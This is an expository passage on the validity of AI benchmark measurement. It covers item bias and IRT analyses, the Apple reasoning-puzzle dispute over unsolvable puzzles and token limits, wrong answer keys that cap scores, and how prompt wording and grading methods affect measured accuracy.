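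Items can also cluster by features unrelated to the construct. In a set of 1,000 items meant to test basic deduction, a typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues grouped the items by which models passed them and got three clusters, which largely followed the answer word, such as "mouse" or "wolf". The models apparently differed partly in their preference for certain animals. A model that relies on common sense may answer "wolf" whatever the premises are, and so fail the items whose answer is "mouse". Those failures do count against its deduction, because the premises gave the answer. But its successes on the "wolf" items are then weak evidence that it can deduce, and its total score depends on how often each animal is the answer.

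The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, built *BenchMIRT* (2026), a form of item response theory (IRT) in which each item can depend on several abilities at once. The researchers applied it to results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions across 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark was for, the method found two main dimensions, which the researchers named general reasoning and safety.

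Most of the benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but BBQ did not. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and people usually group it with safety benchmarks. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. One question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong because of a prejudice about age, or because it loses track of who did what. Ai2 concludes that a low BBQ score may reflect poor reasoning more than unsafe behaviour.

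The near-zero correlation with safety needs more caution. Most of the safety benchmarks in the collection test whether models refuse harmful requests, so the "safety" dimension largely reflects what those benchmarks have in common. Social bias could be a real tendency that has little to do with refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzes eight safety benchmarks and finds that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in models' abilities. Three factors explained 77%, and one of them, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to strictness in refusing. Ai2 also acknowledges that other benchmarks might have produced other dimensions, and that its models all date from March 2025 or earlier.

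The correlation between reasoning ability and BBQ scores doesn't prove that BBQ's items require reasoning. Developers who build stronger reasoners may also work harder to remove bias, which would make reasoning and BBQ scores rise together. To separate these explanations, someone could simplify the text of the BBQ items without changing the stereotypes and see whether weak reasoners improve.

### A bias that runs through every item

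DIF analysis can miss added difficulty that affects every item equally, because it compares takers of the same ability and usually estimates ability from the same test. Suppose the harness makes every item harder for family B by an amount d. In the one-parameter form, the chance that a B model of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b depends on θ − (b + d), which equals (θ − d) − b. The model therefore performs exactly like one whose ability is lower by d. Matching on total score pairs it with a less able A model that has the same chance of success on every item, so the analysis finds no difference between the families.

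A bias that affects most items is almost as misleading. If 90 of 100 items are unfairly hard for model family B, B models are better than A models with the same total scores. The B models will do better on the ten fair items, which may then look biased in B's favour.

An analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) can miss difficulty that a language adds to every item. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. To compare each language with English, they used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. They still found DIF after this adjustment, and they traced the instability to specific items that became harder or easier in translation. Because they wanted to find such items, the adjustment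 deliberately removes any difficulty that a language adds to all items alike. If a model did well on the mathematics problems in English and badly throughout in Swahili, this kind of analysis would leave out that difference. Poor mathematics is an unlikely explanation for it, because the same model took both versions.

The choice of what to match on can also create or remove apparent bias. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. When they matched models on their overall tendency to refuse, which takes the place of ability here, 13 of the 398 items showed DIF. When they matched models on their tendency to refuse each type of request separately (direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text), only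 one item did.

The drop may have occurred without any single item being unfair. If one developer's models are stricter about copyright and the other's about direct requests, two models with equal totals will differ on both kinds of item. But the narrower matching could also have hidden an unfairness that affected, say, every copyright item. Stewart and colleagues similarly note that matching within a category can hide real differences between developers. They also compared closed models with models whose weights can be downloaded, and found no DIF despite average scores of 0.776 and 0.507. That gap could reflect a real difference in refusal or a fault common to all the items, and DIF analysis cannot distinguish between the two.

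Finding this kind of bias requires evidence from outside the test. An evaluator can change the suspected factor and rerun the items, as Anthropic did with the grading of CORE-Bench, or measure the same ability with a test that doesn't share the factor.

### Few models and many relatives

Human tests often have thousands of takers, whereas an AI benchmark may have several thousand items and only a hundred models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. They found that classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster methods gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow the usual bell curve.

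Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same instability in real data. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items using one half, and checked them on the other. On average, the items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 76%. An evaluator who drops or keeps items based on such estimates should therefore check the estimates on models that weren't used to produce them.

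The shortage is worse when models come from the same developer, because they share training data and methods and tend to make the same mistakes. In the worked example, the odds ratio of 3.6 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 7 if the 200 models are independent. If they came in groups of ten near-copies, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent models. The interval would widen to about 0.4 to 30, which includes 1, the value that indicates no DIF. Stewart and colleagues had 11 Anthropic models to spread over three ability bands, an average of fewer than four per band.

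Evaluators can leave out models that are near-copies of each other. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models, chosen so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. This removes the closest duplicates, but the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Some correlation is natural because certain items are hard for all models, and it is difficult to say how much of the rest comes from shared ancestry.

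### Reading load in a mathematics test

Even with unlimited independent models, DIF analysis could only establish that some factor affects one group more than another. Whether the factor is irrelevant depends on the claim someone wants to make. Messick calls this question "tricky and contentious" and gives an example from school mathematics. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted.

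Reading is a harder case. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, and its makers attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Suppose a model fails a long problem about a baker whose solution is 12 × 4 − 9, but answers 39 when given only the expression. The failure is good reason to doubt that the model can help a child with written homework, which also requires reading, but no reason to think it can't do arithmetic. Messick accepts this reasoning for predictions, where the reading in a test is relevant if the real task requires reading.

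The claim that the model is poor at mathematical reasoning falls between these two. A reader of the baker's problem has to decide to multiply for the trays and subtract for the unsold loaves. That decision is part of understanding the text, and also a large part of what schools teach as mathematics. The bare sum doesn't require it, so getting the sum right can't show that the model failed the original problem only because of the reading.

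An evaluator could get better evidence by shortening the sentences and replacing rare words while keeping the mathematics the same, or by asking the model questions about the passage that need no calculation. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing secondary skills such as reading separately, and labelling each GSM8K problem by how much reading and how much reasoning it requires. If the model understands the passage and still fails the simplified problem, difficulty with reading is no longer a good excuse. If it succeeds once the wording is simpler, most people would accept that the original failure was not mathematical. Some might still insist that extracting the mathematics from untidy prose is the ability that matters, but that is a different claim.

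Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes settling such questions before anyone builds the test. Under this procedure, evaluators state the capability precisely, work out what a system would need to have it, and then check whether the proposed test separates systems that meet those requirements from systems that succeed in some simpler way. The procedure emphasizes internal mechanisms more than many claims require, since a parent choosing a homework helper may not care how it reaches the answer. But stating the claim first makes it harder for developers and critics to redefine what counts as mathematical ability once they have seen the result.

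## Impossible items, wrong answer keys and output limits

No test-taker, however able, can pass an item if the problem has no solution, the answer key is wrong, or a complete answer is longer than the taker can write. Failure on such an item is equally likely whether or not the system has the ability being tested (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence about that ability. Impossible puzzles and output limits were at issue in a dispute that began with a paper from Apple in June 2025. The puzzles are simple enough that anyone can check much of the dispute by counting moves.

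### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They wanted tasks that they could make harder step by step without changing the rules, and they chose four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never with a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
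- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. They slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour, and the shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

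The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller relative of R1. For comparison, the researchers also ran DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, and Claude without thinking. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. A program played out each list of moves. A list passed only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but it didn't have to be the shortest solution.

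On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds' accuracy fell to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also started to write shorter chains of thought, even though most of their token budget was unused. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

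### The boat for three

The most famous reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The paper pointed out that many of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. For puzzles with four or more pairs, the Apple researchers used a boat that holds three people, and a boat that size can get at most five pairs across, however many trips it makes.

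When there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold complete pairs, because an actor across the river from their own agent would be with someone else's, which the rules forbid. The boat carries three people, so the first crossing that puts agents on the far bank can leave at most three pairs there. Then either all the agents take the boat back, which undoes the progress, or one complete pair does, which leaves at most two pairs across. Only one new pair can cross at a time after that, which brings the total back to three before the boat has to return again. The only way out of this loop is for all the agents still on the near bank to cross together. This is possible with five pairs, because there can be just three agents left, but with six pairs there are at least four, which is more than the boat can carry.

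Failures on puzzles with six or more pairs therefore should not count against a model. Lawsen adds that models received zeros for correctly recognizing unsolvable puzzles, but the reply contains no example of this. A model would have scored zero whether it noticed that the puzzle was unsolvable or wrote illegal moves.

In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They also pointed out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings with the two-person boat used at that size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by about the fourth crossing. The impossible puzzles made the results on large puzzles meaningless, but they can't have caused the failures on small ones.

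*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), restricted River Crossing to solvable cases and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, ten attempts at each setting. Gemini easily solved the puzzles with a boat for two, and with a boat for four it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, the largest solvable case for a boat of that size. The researchers attribute Apple's poor results to the unsolvable puzzles. That goes too far, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which was a fair test. Gemini's success shows that not all reasoning models share this failure.

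Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs is also less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four can repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one back without ever separating an actor from their agent. This gets all 100 pairs across in 197 crossings without any search. Still, if a model can write out that many correct crossings, the length of an answer alone does not make it fail.

### What fits in 64,000 tokens

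Lawsen's second objection was that large Hanoi puzzles need more output than the models could produce. Willison's early reaction to the dispute, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, also described the models as running out of output tokens. Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move, so the length of a complete list is easy to work out.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
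|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

A model with this budget could not pass at 13 disks or more, however good it was at the puzzle. Twelve disks would be tight, since the chain of thought also uses part of the budget. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But accuracy collapsed at 7 or 8 disks, where a model could have written out the entire solution at least 25 times.

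The first version of Lawsen's reply reached a different result because it assumed that a model rewrites the whole list at every step of its reasoning. The total then grows with the square of the number of moves and would pass 64,000 tokens at 7 disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail. Lawsen withdrew the assumption after commenters pointed out that models don't work this way on large puzzles. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on whether output limits explain the failures in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models only 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to 8 disks. The models still collapsed, although no answer reached the limit.

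Lawsen's revised argument is that the models chose to stop. In one informal replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long. Some failures may well have happened this way, and a score of zero doesn't distinguish them from mistakes. But stopping early produces an incomplete list, not an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, only about 500 tokens into the list. With 10 disks it came around move 100 of 1,023.

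The third objection concerned Blocks World. As Lawsen quotes the prompt, it asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the grader accepted any legal solution. Finding a shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly for every large puzzle, whereas a nearly shortest one is easy to find. A model that followed the prompt would therefore have worked on a much harder problem than the grader required. This could matter with dozens of blocks, but it can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks, because four blocks on three stacks have just 360 possible arrangements. The later version of Apple's paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

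### How small errors add up

A simpler explanation for much of the Hanoi collapse is that one wrong move ruins the whole solution. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it solves n disks with probability

P(solve) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with 8 disks. Over 255 moves, that corresponds to getting each move right 99.3% of the time. At the same accuracy per move, it should solve 81% of puzzles with 5 disks, 43% with 7 and only 3% with 9. In 25 attempts at 9 disks, it would have about a 43% chance of solving none. The model did collapse at 9 disks, but a drop this sharp can appear on a graph even if the model gets no worse at any single move.

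Shojaee and colleagues rejected a related explanation after running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token. The model collapsed at 8 disks, slightly earlier than with random sampling. This shows that random sampling didn't cause the collapse, but accumulated errors still could have, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

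A constant error rate is probably not the whole explanation either. If it were, models should be equally accurate over the first few dozen moves in puzzles of every size. Yet some models made a mistake before the 50th move with 12 disks, even though they got through more than 100 moves with 10. The shrinking chains of thought also suggest that models handle large puzzles differently. Even so, a drop in score from 43% to 3% when the solution becomes four times as long is weak evidence that the models have reached the limit of some ability.

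### Choosing a move and carrying it out

Lawsen tried to test models' understanding of the Tower of Hanoi without requiring them to list every move, by asking for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable figure. The program is a textbook example, and the same few lines work for any number of disks. The test therefore shows that the models could produce the method, possibly from memory, but not that they could carry it out move by move.

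Dellibarda Varela and colleagues still required the full sequence of moves, but avoided a long answer by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then starting a new request from the resulting position. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, and an output limit can't be the cause because each answer was short. The exact breaking point is uncertain, since ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Two copies of the model working together did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks, mostly making legal moves back and forth without progress.

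Su and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they lost track of where the disks were. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 a tool that made each move, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than they did when writing the whole solution at once, and they often cycled through the same positions. Su and colleagues ran each case only once, so the size of the difference means little, but the tool clearly did not prevent the failures.

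Errors in choosing a move would explain this result, and Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that such errors dominate in Tower of Hanoi. They put the best strategy in the prompt, asked for one move at a time together with the resulting position, and scored the move and the position separately. In Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly went wrong by picking the wrong disk or peg. In Checker Jumping, it usually picked a correct move but then wrote down the wrong board, for instance by dropping one R from a long row of them. The disks have different numbers, but every red checker is written as R. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, an excuse that a further experiment could confirm or refute.

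How an error can be fixed depends on its type. On single Hanoi moves with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time. A harness can remove most occasional errors like these by asking for the same move several times and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into single steps and votes on them in this way. It solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

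Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, did this at a few steps in Checker Jumping. With votes on single moves, it solved 100% of puzzles with 14 checkers a side, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. A simple limit on complexity can't explain why it failed with 15 checkers a side but solved nearly every puzzle with 16. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead from neighbouring positions whenever its votes disagreed. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 checkers a side and, after an adjustment to the first round of voting, 80% of those with 17. The model and the rules were the same, so its earlier failures were not evidence that it couldn't solve these puzzles.

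### Newer models

A later paper, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), points the same way. It reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently finds shortest or nearly shortest plans in Blocks World, and that its reasoning grows in step with the length of the plan instead of shrinking. But *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports sharp collapses on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, in models from 2025.

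The clearest evidence about how 2026 models handle long procedures comes from a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built hidden logical formulas out of many terms. A model sees the first terms and 32 rows of data, and has to find the next term. This requires cancelling the effect of every known term on every row. With 255 known terms, that means 8,160 small checks. The answer is only three numbers, so output length doesn't excuse a failure.

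| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Opus 4.8, no code | Sol 5.6, with code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors. Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts, so without code both models did about as badly as chance on the longest formulas. Koplow and colleagues also let two smaller models solve one problem with code, then left the working program in view but stopped them from running any more code. Both fell to near chance on the next problem, so having the right program did not help them unless a computer ran it. Whether a test may fairly forbid code depends on what it is supposed to measure, but a failure without code is poor evidence about a system that will be able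 to use it.

Both sides of the original dispute were therefore partly right. Lawsen was right that six pairs can't cross in a boat for three, that the solution for 13 disks doesn't fit in 64,000 tokens, and that models that failed to write out the Hanoi moves could still write a program to produce them. Shojaee and colleagues were right that their models broke down long before either obstacle applied, on puzzles as short as 11 moves, and that being told the method hardly helped. But we can't infer a fundamental limit on reasoning from unreliable execution, or intact reasoning from knowledge of a famous program. For Tower of Hanoi, the evidence best supports the claim that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent steps without a mistake unless something else checked or ran the steps for them.

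### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

Someone has to read a test item to find out whether its answer key is wrong. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes ambiguous questions, incorrect keys, and grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". Reading thousands of questions takes a lot of work, and grading faults take even more work to find because a reviewer also has to read the models' answers. The lab's "Fantastic Bugs" method narrows the search by ranking items by how likely they are to be flawed.

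Like the item analysis of MMLU, the method looks for items that models with higher total scores are no more likely to pass. It also compares items in pairs, since models that pass one sound item should be at least as likely as other models to pass another. Its three statistics catch different faults. A language model can also review each question with its answer key and a few sample answers, and people then check its verdicts. On the benchmark with the best result of the nine tested, experts confirmed that 84% of the 50 most suspicious items were flawed. This figure doesn't show how many flawed items the method missed.

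ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai school and professional exams, had faults that would be hard to guess from a score and that only a native speaker was likely to notice. Scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which made the official answer wrong. Other items asked for a logical deduction but depended on Thai social norms.

The statistics can't flag an item that every model fails, because there are no differences between models to correlate. They would miss a six-pair river crossing, for example. Such items need a different check, such as a reference solution that the grader accepts or a proof that a solution exists.

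Grading faults can be far more common than wrong keys. The lab checked how a public leaderboard scored the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, and found about 30 invalid items. About 28 of these had grading faults, and one had a wrong key. Grading faults affect some models more than others because they depend on how a model writes its answers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the lab's revision and second from the top after it.

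### The highest score an able system can get

Suppose a share d of a benchmark's items are broken. A system that passes a share a of the sound items, and matches the key on a share g of the broken ones, gets

score = (1 − d) × a + d × g

If the keys are wrong, g is close to zero for a system that answers correctly, so even a perfect system scores only 1 − d. The Stanford lab quotes an error rate of 5% for GSM8K, which would cap the score at 95%. It also reports that human reviewers found 88 invalid questions out of 997, which would put the cap at about 91%.

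A 95% cap on scores is harmless for weak systems but not for strong ones. The following figures assume that 5% of the items are broken and that no system passes them.

| Share of sound items passed | Score | Share of failures due to broken items |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

The number of broken items is the same in every row, but strong systems fail few sound items, so broken items make up a larger share of their failures. When a system that passes 99% of sound items fails an item, there is an 84% chance that the item is broken. If a critic collects a leading model's remaining errors on an old benchmark, most of them may therefore be due to mistakes by the people who wrote the benchmark.

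Near the cap, even comparisons between systems become unreliable. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are ambiguous, and a good system matches the key on each of those about half the time. If one system passes 99.5% of the 950 sound items and another passes 99%, the first should score about five items higher. But chance on the ambiguous items alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of five items, so the weaker system will score higher fairly often.

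A score above the cap is also suspect. If 5% of the keys are wrong and a system scores 97%, its answers must have matched the wrong key on at least two-fifths of the affected items. The system may have made the same natural mistake as the person who wrote the key, guessed the keyed answer on multiple-choice questions, or seen the answers in training.

Auditors who want to remove the cap that flawed items put on scores will find flaws fastest among the items that strong systems fail. But if they repair only those items, they raise the strong systems' scores and leave uncorrected the wrong answer keys that those systems happened to match. Also checking a random sample of the passed items would let auditors estimate how many undeserved successes remain.

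## Prompt wording and answer format

A capable system may fail even a solvable item with a correct answer key because of the question's wording or the required answer format. A failure under one wording counts against an ability only to the extent that a system with that ability would probably have passed under the same wording. Grammar is convenient for checking this because researchers can keep the sentences fixed and change only how they question the model.

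### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so researchers can calculate the probability it gives to a whole sentence. They can test the model's grammar without asking it a question, by checking whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" gets a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares this method with a direct question: "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct in English?" The model had to respond with 1 or 2.

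Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using 650 sentence pairs from the grammar benchmark BLiMP and a second set of pairs. Each question appeared with the sentences in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. The models generally did better when judged by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences than when asked to choose between them. When asked, models from the Pythia and OLMo families scored close to chance at every size tested. Someone who only asked the question might have concluded that these models knew no grammar.

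The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models grew, though the evidence for this was weaker for grammar (p = 0.046) than for predicting the last word of a passage. A small model's wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weaker evidence of poor grammar than a large model's, because small models that have learned the grammar are more likely to get the question wrong anyway. All 13 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

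### Training for people, none for models

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four GPT-2 models gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Without a phrase like "near the cabinet", the models almost always got the inner verb right. With such a phrase, all four fell below chance on that verb when a singular noun stood between two plural ones, as in "keys", "man" and "cabinets". People in an earlier Italian experiment also found the inner verb harder but stayed above chance.

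*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the people had received instructions, practice with examples, and feedback, whereas the models saw only the test sentences. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test on two versions of Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and put two or eight example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger model did better than people on almost every structure. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure, even after their training.

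Lampinen's result doesn't show that GPT-2 could have done the task, because Chinchilla is a different and larger model. But size alone is unlikely to explain Chinchilla's success, since the much larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance in the hardest condition without examples. Two sentences are hardly enough to teach a model English agreement, so the examples probably helped Chinchilla by indicating what kind of text would follow. The obvious next experiment is to give GPT-2 the same examples. Until then, the original study is good evidence that GPT-2 fails on these sentences without preparation, but only weak evidence that people would do better under equal conditions.

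Including worked examples in a prompt can also make a model less accurate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a legal task in which GPT-5.4 had to say whether a contract clause was a promise not to sue. It got 83 of 154 cases right (53.9%) with examples and 143 right (92.9%) without them. About half of the correct answers were "yes", but with examples GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time, so its low score was almost no evidence about its ability to read contracts. Only this task was rerun without examples, so GPT-5.4's poor results on four other classification tasks may have been genuine failures. On Ukrainian court documents, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) found that examples made four of seven models less accurate at identifying the type of case. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 92.7%.

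### How much of the sensitivity comes from grading

Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, a figure that Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) cite in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Results like this led many researchers to see sensitivity to wording as a basic weakness of language models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the problem was in the grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and for most of the benchmarks they compared two ways of grading. The older methods extract an answer by a fixed rule or, for multiple-choice questions, compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. In the alternative, a second language model read the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether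 the response meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when Hua and colleagues scored it by comparing option probabilities. The standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point when a language model judged the answers instead. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge isn't always necessary, since on the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

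Whether probabilities or written answers give the fairer test depends on the model. Hu and Frank, whose findings seem to contradict those of Hua and colleagues, got better results from probabilities than from answers. They tested base models, for which continuing a text is familiar and answering a question is an extra demand. Hua and colleagues tested models trained to follow instructions. Such a model might begin its reply with "The answer is", in which case the probabilities of the bare letters A to D may be a poor guide to what it would have written.

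Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so an average can barely change even when many individual answers do. Their conclusion that sensitivity is largely an artifact is therefore much safer for average scores than for single answers.

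Rigid matching has also distorted tests of social reasoning. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) audited three of them in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, including ToMi, whose stories follow people and objects that move around. ToMi accepts only an exact string as the answer. In about 30% of the responses it marked wrong, the model had given a true but less specific answer, such as the room instead of the container in it. The questions didn't make clear how specific an answer had to be. GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85% on a cleaned version of the test.

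The usual procedure also gives models each ToMi question on its own, whereas people answer all the questions about a story in sequence. When Mousavi and colleagues gave the models more context, which is closer to the human conditions, the score of OpenAI's o1 on the cleaned test rose from 86% to 91%, but GPT-4's fell from 85% to 82%.

### Evidence from 2026

According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models may no longer need carefully crafted examples, but phrasing, the requested output format and the available tools can still affect their behavior. The size of the effect depends on what a study varies and what it measures.

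Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. The first was a plain request for the answer, the second assigned an expert role and prescribed a method, and the third required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this high leave little room for differences between prompts, but two small models that scored around 60% showed no significant differences either. For those two, however, Ku couldn't rule out differences of more than two points.

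Ku changed the instructions around each question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves for 13 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Their rewording typically moved average accuracy by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording (correct or incorrect) differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings. For example, a small Qwen model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, both on the original wording and by majority vote, even though the two verdicts differed on 23% of the questions.

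All 13 models scored lower on average, by 3.3 to 6.4 points, when Faghih and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The models may have done better on the original wording because they saw it in training. Faulty paraphrases could also explain part of the drop, since human checkers agreed that a paraphrase had exactly the same meaning as the original in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

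Wording may matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine life on another planet and scores how far the result departs from familiar forms. Under the original prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.26 and GPT-6 Astra 3.07, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 under two of five rewordings. Each average comes from only ten responses, so some of these differences could be chance. Both models, and two others, scored higher under a rewording that used the word "organism" than under the original prompt. A rewording that moves several models' scores in the same direction may have changed the request itself, and "organism" may prompt stranger creatures.

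### Best, average and worst prompt

Let A(p) be the share of a test's items that a system gets right under prompt p. Three quantities then describe its results across a set of prompts:

- best-prompt accuracy is the highest A(p);
- average-prompt accuracy is the mean of A(p), weighted if necessary by how often each prompt occurs in use;
- worst-prompt accuracy is the lowest A(p).

Suppose a system gets 90% under six of ten prompts and 40% under the other four. Its average is (6 × 90 + 4 × 40) / 10 = 70%.

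| Quantity | In the example | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 90% | Whether the system can do the task at all |
| Average prompt | 70% | How reliably it does the task for people who use these wordings equally often |
| Worst prompt | 40% | What people can count on whichever of these wordings they use |

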